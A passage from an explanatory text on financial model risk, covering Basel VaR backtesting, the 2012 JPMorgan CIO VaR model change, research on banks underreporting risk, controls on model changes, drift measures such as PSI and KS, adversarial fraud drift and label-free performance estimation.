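| 2 | 25.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| 4 or fewer | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 56.1% |

If supervisors reject every model with five or more exceptions, they will reject about 11% of accurate models and accept about 44% of models whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should (2% of the time instead of 1%). If half of all models are accurate and half have the 2% rate, about a third of the models that pass are faulty, since 43.9 / (43.9 + 89.2) = 33%.

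More data would help, but slowly. Over 750 trading days, or about three years, a cut-off of 12 exceptions would reject about 8% of accurate models and still miss about 18% of those with the 2% rate. By then, the bank will probably have changed the model or its portfolio. The calculation also assumes that exceptions on different days are independent, but real exceptions tend to cluster in market turmoil, which makes one year's count an even weaker guide.

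Because no single cut-off works well, the Committee uses three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, five to nine is amber, and ten or more is red. The multiplier in the bank's capital requirement for trading risk is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone.

These multipliers leave some room to profit from understating risk. Suppose daily trading results follow a normal distribution and a bank understates its VaR and its capital needs by the same percentage. If the understatement is 10%, the true exception rate is about 1.8%, and the bank has slightly better than even odds of staying in the green zone for the year, where no penalty applies. At 20%, the rate is about 3.1%, or around eight exceptions a year, for which the multiplier is 1.88. Since 0.8 × 1.88 / 1.50 is almost exactly 1, the penalty cancels the saving, but the bank still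 benefits from the saving until the exceptions accumulate.

The count also ignores the size of each loss. A trader might sell protection against a crash that happens on one day in 300. The position would have little effect on a 1% VaR, however much the bank could lose. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, is more sensitive to such losses. Basel's current rules use it to set capital requirements, though they still use VaR for the backtest.

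### Defences in the Basel test

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* contains several defences against backtests that make a model look better than it is. For example, if a bank can't produce its VaR or its profit and loss for a day, that day counts as an exception. Without this rule, a system failure on a bad day could keep that day out of the record.

Banks must also leave fees and commissions out of the comparison. Suppose a trading book with a VaR of $10 million loses $10.5 million on its positions and earns $1 million in fees. Including the fees would reduce the loss to $9.5 million, so it would no longer count as an exception. The rules also require banks to compare VaR with both the actual result and the result they would have had if they had kept the previous day's closing positions. The higher of the two exception counts applies, so gains from trading during the day can't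 hide a poor forecast of the risk in those positions.

Each trading desk that wants to use an internal model for capital undergoes a separate profit and loss attribution test. The test compares the daily profit or loss from the desk's risk model with the result of revaluing the previous day's positions in the pricing models that the bank uses to report profits. The desk passes if the rank correlation between the two series is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. It fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12, and the bank must then calculate the desk's capital with a formula set by regulators. Results in between put the desk in an amber zone.

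A bank can sometimes adjust the risk model's input data to match the data used in the revaluation, for instance when the two come from different vendors. It must document and justify the adjustment, and calculate the results with and without it. It can't adjust the revaluation data to fit the risk model, because the revaluation is the benchmark, and a bank that could change it could make almost any model pass.

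The official number of exceptions can be lower than the raw number. A bank may leave out an exception that it can trace to a risk with too little market data to model, if the capital held against that risk exceeds the loss and the supervisor doesn't object. The rule is reasonable, but a reviewer should ask for both counts.

### JPMorgan's new risk model in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank didn't need for loans. Its London traders also built a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the portfolio's losses in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

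In January 2012 the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million while the CIO waited for approval of a new VaR model, which one of the CIO's own analysts had developed. The new model took effect at the end of January and cut the CIO's VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million, well below its limit. The CIO's traders went on to enlarge the portfolio.

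In April the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter. On 10 May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

Part of the reduction came from a mistake. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model relied on spreadsheets that staff filled by copying data by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended answer is 10 / 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10 / 210, or 4.8%. The error halved the measured movement, which probably lowered VaR.

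It is hard to say how much of this was deliberate. Work on the new model had begun before the January breaches, and people in the CIO believed that the old model overstated the risk. The spreadsheet error looks like carelessness. But the CIO was over its limit, had built the model itself, and was pressing for quick approval, and people rarely look hard for errors in a result they want. The Senate investigators recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's stated risk or capital requirement. This is sensible because it doesn't require anyone to prove intent first.

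The CIO's traders had also begun to value their positions more favourably, which reduced the losses they reported. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter net income by $459 million. A backtest compares reported losses with VaR, and here both figures were wrong. The halved VaR made an exception more likely, but the smaller reported losses made one less likely.

### Do banks understate risk when capital is scarce?

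Showing whether banks in general distort their risk measures takes evidence from more than one bank's disaster. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) looks for a pattern in the VaR exceptions that large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe disclosed from 2002 to 2012. An accurate 99% model should produce about 0.6 exceptions a quarter. A bank that underreports its risk will have more exceptions, because its losses will exceed its VaR more often.

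One study found that when a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions (days when its losses exceeded its own risk estimate) in the following quarter. The effect was stronger for banks with large trading operations and in periods when the whole financial system was under stress. A bank short of capital gains most from reporting a low risk figure, since a higher one could force it to raise money or sell assets.

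Much of this pattern could arise without manipulation. A VaR model that uses past data reacts slowly when markets become more volatile, and volatile markets can also reduce a bank's capital. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014), two Federal Reserve economists, found that large banks' VaR was very conservative before the 2008 crisis but produced too many exceptions, in clusters, during it. Slow models could explain that result too.

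Begley and colleagues used the Basel multiplier to try to separate the two explanations. The multiplier is flat for the first four exceptions and rises at the fifth, so the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly at a point unrelated to market conditions. They found that underreporting varied with this benefit, as would be expected if banks respond to the incentive. This is better evidence than the link with capital alone, but it is still indirect, because they inferred motives from exceptions and did not examine the banks' models.

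Banks can also overstate their risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, studied 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks and found two exceptions, against an expected 74. Caution may explain this, since exceptions attract awkward questions from supervisors. But overstatement is still a failure of the measure, because a limit set on the assumption that VaR is accurate would restrict those banks' traders more than intended. The finding is compatible with that of Begley and colleagues, since a bank can be cautious in good times and less so when capital runs short.

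Later research on loans also suggests that banks underreport risk when they benefit from doing so. When several banks lend jointly to one company, each estimates that company's chance of default. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrowers. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used German loan data and found that banks systematically underreported risk after capital requirements began to depend on their own models, especially where they had more to gain. These studies make it more plausible that banks act on this incentive, but neither repeats the test of VaR.

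### The Basel rules in 2026

Countries are still changing these rules as they adopt them. In the United States, the Federal Reserve proposed a revised version in March 2026. According to LSEG's *Regulators reassessing the FRTB internal models approach*, the proposal would remove the rank correlation from the attribution test, and failing the test would have no automatic regulatory consequences for three years. The EU has delayed its version of the market-risk rules until 1 January 2027, and the European Commission adopted targeted amendments in June 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026).

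Britain plans to start its wider Basel reforms on the same day but to delay those for internal models of market risk until 1 January 2028. KPMG's *Basel 3.1* reports that the PRA consulted in June 2026 on how to calibrate and run the tests such models must pass.

Many banks may avoid the Basel tests for internal capital models by using the regulators' formula. Bank of Montreal and UBS have done so (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect the reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). A bank that uses the formula for capital may still use VaR to set traders' limits, as the CIO did. It then needs its own checks on the VaR model, because the Basel tests no longer provide them.

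### Controlling changes to models and measures

The most direct safeguard is to let researchers propose changes to a model's live settings but allow only someone outside the research team to make them. Researchers can still work freely on a copy of the model. The reviewer also needs to know what each change does. A reviewer at Two Sigma who saw only that a parameter had changed from one number to another might have approved it, so the request should show the model's correlation with other models before and after the change.

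Some trading models need new parameters every day, so it would be impractical for a person to approve each one. A firm can approve a range and an updating procedure in advance, let the software make routine changes, and send anything outside the range to a reviewer. The researcher working on the model should not be able to edit the range.

The firm should then compare the live settings with the approved ones. It can store a cryptographic hash of each approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and compare it with the hash of the file in use. A nightly comparison would have found a lasting change to one of Two Sigma's models within a day. It could still miss a change that someone made and reversed between comparisons, so the database should also record every write in a log that its users can't edit. The firm should treat a write as a warning sign if it has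 no approved ticket or doesn't match the ticket's description.

A hash can confirm that the settings match the approved version, but not that the model deserved approval. To check that, someone independent has to recompute the measure from the original data, using test data that the model's builder didn't choose. For a correlation limit, the validator should also collect the live forecasts and recalculate the correlation every month. If the approved correlation was 0.3 and the live figure is 0.9, 20 independent daily observations are enough to rule out chance for practical purposes.

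Comparing settings and recomputing the measure work best together. If the correlation has risen but the settings match, the market may have changed, or another team may have released a similar model. If the settings differ, the firm needs to know who changed them. If the settings match but the validator's figure differs from the reported one on the same data, the reporting calculation is probably wrong.

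When a firm replaces a risk measure, it should keep running the old one alongside the new one. A backtest may need years to show which is more accurate, but the firm can see the difference between their results on the first day. At JPMorgan, the same positions had a VaR of $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. A validator could have started with the old model and replaced one component at a time, recording how much each change lowered the result. Recalculating the volatility outside the spreadsheet would probably have exposed the division error.

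The limit also needs review when the model changes. If a new model halves the VaR of an unchanged portfolio, keeping the same limit lets traders take twice as much risk. Halving the CIO's $95 million limit to match would have given $47.5 million, and the office would still have been 39% over it. A bank may decide that the old model was too strict and that its traders should be allowed to take more risk, but it should make that decision openly, with approval from someone who doesn't share in the traders' bonuses.

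A firm can also look for a pattern across many changes, including those to other measures that staff can adjust, such as alert thresholds. For each change, it should record who asked for it, how close that team was to a limit or bonus target, and whether the change made the measure look better or worse. Suppose 14 of the last 16 changes to risk models lowered reported risk. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance of 14 or more decreases would be about 0.2%. The firm might have a good explanation, such as old models that were deliberately cautious. It should still check whether the decreases came mostly from teams close to their limits, which cautious old models alone wouldn't explain.

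## Drift measures and the changes they miss

A model can receive all its data, with its settings unchanged, and still go wrong because the firm's customers or their behaviour have changed. The outcome labels that would reveal this may take months to arrive, so most firms also compare the model's current inputs and scores with those from an earlier period. This comparison is quick and inexpensive, but it can raise an alarm when nothing has changed and miss a change that costs the firm a lot of money.

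### The population stability index

To calculate PSI, a firm divides its customers into bands, such as ten ranges of credit score. If pᵢ is the share of customers in band i in the earlier period and qᵢ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

For each band, the population stability index (PSI) multiplies the change in the band's share by the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old one, then adds up the results. The two factors always have the same sign, so a fall in one band can't cancel a rise in another. PSI is zero only if every band has the same share as before.

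By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change, a value between 0.1 and 0.2 calls for a closer look, and anything higher counts as a significant shift. Some banks use 0.25 instead of 0.2 as the upper limit. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the limits of 0.10 and 0.25 to an example in a 1994 book on credit scoring, which didn't connect them to any particular size of shift. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use such limits without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

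Suppose each of ten bands holds 10% of customers, and then 1% of all customers move from one band to another. One band falls to 9% and the other rises to 11%, so

PSI = (−0.01) · ln(0.09 / 0.10) + 0.01 · ln(0.11 / 0.10) ≈ 0.002.

This is a fiftieth of the lower limit. If the bands contain a million card payments, 10,000 have moved, ten times the number of frauds in the earlier example of a month's payments. For PSI to reach 0.1, about 6.5% of all customers would have to move between these two bands, or nearly two-thirds of those in the first.

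A large shift in a portfolio can produce only a small PSI. One portfolio that Potgieter and colleagues studied, from a South African financial firm, had 10,000 customers in 20 bands that should each have held 500. Two of the bands held only 150 and 170, yet PSI was 0.106, barely above the lower limit.

This low sensitivity can be reasonable for a credit scorecard. Applicants change all the time, rebuilding a scorecard is expensive, and moving 1% of applicants to a neighbouring band will usually have little effect on total defaults. Low sensitivity is a much bigger problem for a fraud model, because fraud may make up only 0.1% of all cases.

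*A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a firm can also report how far the two distributions overlap. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band. It is 99% in the ten-band example and about 89% in the South African portfolio. A manager can understand "11% of customers have moved" more easily than "PSI is 0.106", although neither figure shows whether the move matters.

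### False alarms in small samples

PSI also picks up random differences between samples. When the old and new shares are close, ln(q/p) is approximately (q − p)/p, so PSI is approximately Σ (q − p)²/p. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the standard chi-square statistic for comparing two sets of counts. If nothing has changed, and the samples contain n and m customers in B bands, then

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) · χ²,

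where χ² is a random quantity that follows the chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model*, checked this formula with 10,000 simulated pairs of samples in ten bands. The average PSI was within 2% of the value that the formula predicts.

Suppose a small lender compares 100 applicants from January with 100 from June, using ten bands. The factor is 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02, so PSI exceeds 0.2 whenever χ² exceeds 10. With nine degrees of freedom, the lender would find a "significant shift" in about 35% of comparisons even if its applicant population never changed.

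| Customers in each sample | Average PSI with no change | Chance of PSI above 0.1 | Chance of PSI above 0.2 | Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 35% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 2% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | Almost nil | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | Almost nil | Almost nil | 0.0034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | Almost nil | Almost nil | 0.000034 |

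The figures for 100 customers are probably a little low. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 customers and compared them with fixed shares in ten equal bands, which gives the same factor of 0.02. The formula gives about a 19% chance of a PSI above 0.25, but the simulation gave about 24%.

A firm could replace the customary limits with the values in the last column, which would keep the false alarm rate at about 5% for any sample size. Tests on small samples would then miss many real changes. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations, when the average shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation, the PSI test detected the change 32% of the time with 200 cases in each sample and 96% with 1,000.

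Very large samples have the opposite problem, because almost any difference is statistically significant. With a million payments in each period, a PSI of 0.00004 would count as a change, and no fraud team could investigate every shift that small. A firm needs to know both whether a shift is larger than chance would produce and whether it is large enough to matter.

Potgieter and colleagues propose a chi-square test that allows each band to move by a set tolerance before the result counts against the model. The idea is good, but the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 customers in 20 equal bands, the tolerance is about 15 customers per band, or 0.15% of the portfolio. Few lenders would rebuild a scorecard over a shift that small. It would make more sense to derive the tolerance from the loss the firm is willing to accept.

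### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of one feature without dividing them into bands. For each value x, it takes the share of cases at or below x in each sample. The KS statistic is the largest gap between these shares:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

If 40% of last year's applicants and 52% of this year's earned less than £30,000, D is at least 0.12. With 1,000 applicants in each sample, chance alone would produce a D above about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so a D of 0.12 is strong evidence that applicants' incomes have changed.

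The test needs values with a natural order, so it suits incomes but not application channels such as branch, website and phone. In large samples, it also detects very small changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a portfolio of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly any lender would care about the change.

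Firms usually run the test on one feature at a time. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) explains that this can miss a change in how features move together. Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a high or low income and wants a large or small loan.

| Applicants per 1,000 | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| High income, large loan | 400 | 100 |
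| High income, small loan | 100 | 400 |
| Low income, large loan | 100 | 400 |
| Low income, small loan | 400 | 100 |

In both years, 500 applicants have a high income and 500 want a large loan. PSI and the KS statistic are therefore zero for both income and loan size, even though four times as many low-income applicants want large loans in the second year. If the lender uses the four combinations of income and loan size as bands, PSI is about 1.66.

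It isn't practical to do this for every combination of features, since ten features with ten bands each would give ten billion combinations. A lender can instead monitor ratios it knows are important, such as loan size to income. It can also train a second model to tell old cases from new ones, then test that model on cases left out of its training. If the second model does better than guessing, the inputs have changed. In this example, a model that used both features would be right 80% of the time, while a model with only one of them would do no better than chance. Reports of which features a credit model relies on can also mislead, since two correlated features can swap importance while the model's predictions barely change.

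### Concept drift with unchanged inputs

PSI, the KS test and the second model use only the credit model's inputs, or the scores it calculates from them. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything calculated from them, whatever happens to the outcomes. These methods therefore can't detect pure concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of the inputs doesn't. For example, if a model predicts a 5% default rate for 1,000 loans and 100 default instead of 50, it has underestimated the risk by half, but PSI can still be zero.

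More data or a better statistic won't help, because the information isn't in the inputs. The lender needs outcome labels, which have faults of their own, or an estimate of accuracy that relies on further assumptions.

Two experiments illustrate this limit. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) uses 1,370,742 loans that the American lender Lending Club made from 2008 to 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and compared each later year with 2008, using PSI for the features, PSI for the scores, and two measures of the model's confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) applies similar measures to IEEE-CIS, a public set of 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent, and compares five later periods with the first 30 days.

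In both studies, Solozobov altered copies of the data in three ways and compared the results with those from the original data. The first added random noise to three features, with stronger noise in later periods. The second combined noise with altered outcome labels, and the third altered only the labels.

| Change | Lending Club loans | IEEE-CIS payments |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in three features | Feature PSI rose by up to 1.84 and score PSI by up to 0.92 | Detected in 5 of 5 periods |
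| Noise and altered labels | Same readings as with noise alone | Detected in 5 of 5 periods |
| Altered labels only | No change in any reading | Detected in 0 of 5 periods |

In the Lending Club data, altering up to 25% of the labels had no effect on any of the measures. This result was certain in advance, because the measures never use the labels. Solozobov describes it as a check that the software works as the theory requires. Neither study measured how often pure concept drift happens in real lending. A recession would probably change applicants' incomes as well as their chance of default, and the change in incomes would give the lender some warning.

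The IEEE-CIS study changed only fraud labels, from fraudulent to legitimate, which cut the recorded fraud rate to 0.2% in the last period. This altered both the overall fraud rate and the relation between inputs and outcomes, so it wasn't pure concept drift. The measures couldn't detect the change because the inputs stayed the same.

The successful detections are weaker evidence than they appear. The IEEE-CIS study counted a change as detected when a combined score differed by more than 0.05 from the score for the unaltered data, but a bank has no unaltered copy of its live data to compare with. The noise was also artificial, and by the last period its standard deviation was twice that of the feature. Noise that large could make many payment amounts negative, which a simple range check would catch. One person wrote both studies and the monitoring software, so agreement between the studies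 isn't independent confirmation.

The unaltered Lending Club data may be more useful to a bank. Feature PSI was already 0.51 in 2009 and stayed above the study's limit of 0.25 in every later year. From 2012 onwards, all four measures were in alarm without any added noise, so a manager who saw only the alarms could not have noticed the noise in those years. In 2013, adding noise slightly reduced the readings on the two confidence measures, as if the data had become more normal.

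The size of the PSI was also a poor guide to defaults. Between 2013 and 2016, the PSI of the scores fell from 1.03 to 0.70 while the default rate rose from 16% to 24%. The model may have predicted some of that rise, so this doesn't prove that its predictions got worse.

Input measures can also flag a change that has no effect on risk. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two years as a warning sign. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry and many look riskier, although none of them has changed. PSI will rise, and the lender using the scorecard has to find out why before it decides whether to rebuild the model. In this case it could leave marketing enquiries out of the count.

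### Adversarial drift

Adversarial drift comes from people trying to get past a model, so it depends on which model the bank uses, unlike drift from a recession. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe attackers who submit test cases, observe the decisions and then design cases that the model will accept. Only the malicious cases change, and the attackers want the change to go unnoticed. For example, thieves have a reason to find delivery addresses that look normal if a bank's model relies heavily on addresses, or to change payment amounts if it relies on those.

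PSI is poor at detecting this kind of drift. Suppose frauds make up 0.1% of a million payments, and all of them move from one of ten equal score bands to another. PSI would be about 0.00002, or one ten-thousandth of the 0.2 limit. The table above shows that chance alone produces an average PSI of 0.000018 with samples of this size. The model could therefore stop catching fraud entirely, and the drift report would look like that of an ordinary month.

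Sethi and Kantardzic developed a method that counts the cases the model is uncertain about. It ignores many harmless changes in the inputs and so gives fewer false alarms. But attackers who imitate genuine customers well enough will get confident low scores and won't add to that count. In the worst case, the malicious cases look so much like genuine ones that a model retrained on the same features can't separate them.

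"Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data" (2018) recommends that designers prepare for evasion before deploying a model, so that they can detect an attack and recover from it. On simulated attacks, the paper's framework detected the drift and needed labels for less than 6% of cases on average. The tests used cybersecurity data, so the figure may not carry over to payments. A bank can still follow the general advice by keeping a second model that uses different features and doesn't affect which payments the bank approves, so thieves can't learn about it by watching the bank's decisions. If the two models used to agree about a type of payment and now disagree, an analyst should look at some of those payments.

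### Choosing the time windows

A drift measure compares two time windows, and the choice of windows affects which changes it detects. Suppose 1% of all customers move from one of ten equal bands to another every month for eight months. PSI stays below 0.005 if the bank compares each month with the one before, but reaches about 0.18 if it compares the eighth month with the original distribution.

Comparing data with a fixed starting point is better for finding slow change, but it can eventually leave the alarm on permanently, as in the Lending Club data. Comparing with the previous month is better for finding sudden change once the customer population has drifted far from that starting point. Seasonal businesses also need a comparison with the same month last year, since December's card payments differ from November's every year.

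*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that common drift detectors that compare two windows of data have blind spots, which are changes they miss however much data they receive. The choice of windows determines these blind spots, so a better statistic for comparing the same windows won't remove them. Combining detectors with different windows shrinks the blind spots, because a change then has to escape every detector. The paper also finds that detectors that look for change within a single window don't have this weakness.

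It is unclear how much this matters in finance. The paper confirmed the blind spots on synthetic data and noted that such changes might be numerically unstable. Ordinary drift is unlikely to fit a blind spot exactly, but someone who knew a bank's windows would have a better chance of making a change that does, which is another reason to use several windows.

A firm can also choose a window length that keeps expected changes from raising alarms. The same paper used pressure readings from a water network, where demand differs between weekdays and weekends. One-day windows raised alarms at weekends, but one-week windows mainly detected a leak. A payments firm could compare whole weeks to avoid an alarm every Saturday, and check each day of the week separately to catch changes that affect only Saturdays.

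### Choosing bands, sample sizes and segments

Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* that the number of bands and their boundaries can change the value of PSI. PSI also ignores the order of the bands. In the ten-band example, PSI is 0.002 whether the 1% of customers move to the next band or from the best band to the worst. The KS statistic is also the same in both cases, at 0.01. The average score does distinguish the two cases, so it is worth reporting alongside PSI and KS.

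Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend bands that match the bank's rating grades or hold equal numbers of customers. For credit risk, they suggest 10 to 20 bands, with an expected count of at least five per band and preferably ten. They also advise repeating the calculation with different numbers of bands. If PSI is 0.08 with ten bands and 0.22 with 15, the bank should look at the individual bands before deciding anything.

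Equal bands can hide changes in the cases that matter most to a fraud team. In the earlier example, the model flagged 2,000 payments out of a million, but the top tenth of scores contains 100,000. If half of the flagged payments slipped just below the alert threshold, they would still be in the top band and PSI would be zero. Putting a band boundary at the threshold would raise PSI to only about 0.0007. Tracking the number of payments above the threshold works better, since a fall from 2,000 to 1,000 is far too large to be chance.

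An empty band makes PSI infinite. Monitoring software can avoid this by replacing the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on which number the programmer chose. If a band that held 2% of customers is now empty, it adds about 0.11 to PSI with a replacement of 0.0001 and about 0.20 with a replacement of 0.000001. The firm should choose the replacement value in advance or merge the band with its neighbour. It should also report the empty band separately, because the cause may be a broken data field.

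A small lender can reduce false alarms by combining several months of applicants, but it will then find changes later. A larger reference sample helps only up to a point. If the current sample has 200 customers, increasing the reference sample from 200 past customers to a million halves the random part of PSI, and adding more makes almost no further difference.

The lender can also set its own limit by simulation, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe. It draws thousands of random samples of the current size from the original shares, calculates PSI for each, and sets the limit at the value that only 5% of them exceed. This procedure treats the original shares as exact, so it suits a large reference sample. It also works for other drift measures and avoids the chi-square approximation, which is least reliable in small samples.

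Finally, the firm has to decide which groups of customers to monitor separately. Suppose a tenth of a lender's applicants use its new app, and these applicants were initially spread evenly over the ten score bands. If the share of them in the lowest band rises from 10% to 18%, and the share in the highest falls from 10% to 2%, PSI for app applicants is about 0.18, but PSI for all applicants is only about 0.001. For small shifts, PSI grows roughly with the square of the share that moves, so a shift among a tenth of applicants adds about a hundredth as much to the overall PSI as the same shift among all applicants.

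Averages across features can also hide changes. If one feature shifts towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, the average predicted default rate may stay the same. A lender should therefore monitor important features individually as well as the score.

Testing more groups or features produces more false alarms. A lender that tests ten features in each of 20 groups every month would run 200 tests, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms a month. Lowering the rate for each test to 0.1% would reduce that to about one every five months, but would also make small changes harder to find. A reasonable compromise is to set the more sensitive limits for a few groups, chosen in advance, where a change would be expensive, such as new products and customers close to the approval cut-off.

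## Estimating performance before outcomes are known

A drift report can show that a model's inputs have changed, but not whether the model has got worse, and the outcome labels may be months away. Several methods try to estimate how many mistakes the model is making in the meantime, using either the model's own probabilities or a second model trained on its past errors. They give managers a figure they can act on, such as an estimated precision of 72%, which PSI can't provide. But each estimate assumes that some relation found in old labelled data still holds, and people who adapt to the model may be changing that relation.

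### Confidence-based performance estimation

The simplest method takes the model's probabilities at face value. If a fraud model gives a payment a score of 0.8, the payment counts as 0.8 of a fraud and 0.2 of a false alarm. Write sᵢ for the score of payment i and t for the alert threshold. The formulas, as given in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), an astronomy paper that uses the method, are then

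frauds caught ≈ Σ sᵢ, over payments with sᵢ ≥ t

false alarms ≈ Σ (1 − sᵢ), over payments with sᵢ ≥ t

frauds missed ≈ Σ sᵢ, over payments with sᵢ < t.

Estimated precision is therefore the average score of the alerts. The first and third sums together give an estimate of recall.

Suppose a model raises 1,000 alerts and gives each a score of 0.8, so its estimated precision is 80%. Thieves then switch to a new kind of fraud that scores low, while honest customers buying a newly released phone start making payments that resemble the old fraud. The model still raises 1,000 alerts with scores of 0.8, but only 500 of them are fraudulent. True precision has fallen to 50%, while the estimate is still 80%.

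The assumption that failed is calibration:

P(fraud | score = s) = s, for every score s.

Among payments with a score of 0.8, the share of frauds is now 0.5. The calculation cannot reveal this, because the scores are its only input. The documentation of NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool that includes the method, describes the estimates as unbiased only if the assumptions hold.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that the average confidence of a calibrated model is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, and showed how to calculate a confidence interval for that estimate. For the 1,000 alerts, this method gives a 95% interval of about 775 to 825 frauds. The true figure of 500 is far outside the interval, which accounts for chance variation but not for miscalibration. In the paper's experiments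 on synthetic data, this simple estimate often beat more complicated ones, although the ranking depended heavily on the case. Estimation errors were often closely correlated with calibration error.

Calibration errors affect estimates of recall more than estimates of precision. In the earlier example of a million card payments, the model caught 600 frauds and missed 400 among the 998,000 payments it didn't flag. To estimate the missed frauds correctly, the average score of the unflagged payments has to be 0.0004. If it is 0.0002, the method finds only 200 missed frauds and estimates recall at 75% instead of 60%. That is an error of two hundredths of a percentage point in the average score, and few banks could calibrate a model that closely. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) found a similar problem in image classifiers, where confidence-based estimates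 had larger errors for rare classes.

### Adjusting for a changed mix of customers

A model can lose its calibration just because the mix of customers changes. Suppose a lender's model gives a group of loans a default risk of 5%. Four-fifths of the borrowers are homeowners, who default 4% of the time, and one-fifth are students, who default 9% of the time, so 5% is right on average. If the lender then advertises to students until they make up half of the group, the true rate becomes 6.5%.

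Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this. Their method trains a classifier to tell new cases from old labelled ones, and uses its output h(x), the estimated probability that case x is new, to give each old case the weight

w(x) = (number of old cases / number of new cases) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)).

In the example, each old student loan would get a weight of about 2.5 and each homeowner's loan about 0.63. The method then recalibrates the scores on the weighted old loans, which raises a score of 5% to 6.5%, and applies the formulas above to the new loans.

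Białek and colleagues tested their method on US census data, with tasks such as predicting income or employment. They trained models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on 2016 and compared estimated with actual performance in 2017 and 2018, in 36,557 batches of 2,000 people. Their method estimated accuracy and the two other measures they used better than the alternatives did. They also proved that, for a measure such as accuracy, the estimate can't be off by more than the remaining calibration error. But this offers a bank limited reassurance, because it can't measure its current calibration error without current labels.

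The correction also assumes that each type of customer is as risky as before. If the students' default rate rises from 9% to 15%, the group's true rate is 9.5%, but the corrected estimate is still 6.5%.

Input data alone cannot show whether this assumption holds. Suppose 20% of last year's applicants had short credit histories and defaulted 20% of the time, while the others defaulted 5% of the time, for an overall rate of 8%. This year 25% have short histories. If each group is as risky as before, the default rate will be 8.75%. But if short histories are as common as last year among both defaulters and good borrowers, and there are simply more defaulters, the same rise implies a default rate of 23.3%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that any method that is consistently right under one of these explanations will be wrong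 under the other. The second explanation is a fair description of a fraud wave, in which criminals commit more of the same kinds of fraud.

### Predicting the model's errors

A model often makes most of its mistakes on a few kinds of case, and a second model can learn to recognize those cases. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan AI Research use such a second model to raise an alarm when mistakes become more common (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, 2024).

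Their method starts with old cases whose outcomes are known. It uses some of them to train the error model, which predicts the size of the main model's error from the inputs. It uses the rest to set two thresholds, one for a large true error and one for a large predicted error. The method tests many pairs of thresholds and keeps those for which at most a fifth of the cases with a large predicted error have a small true one. It then selects whichever of these pairs finds the most cases with a large true error.

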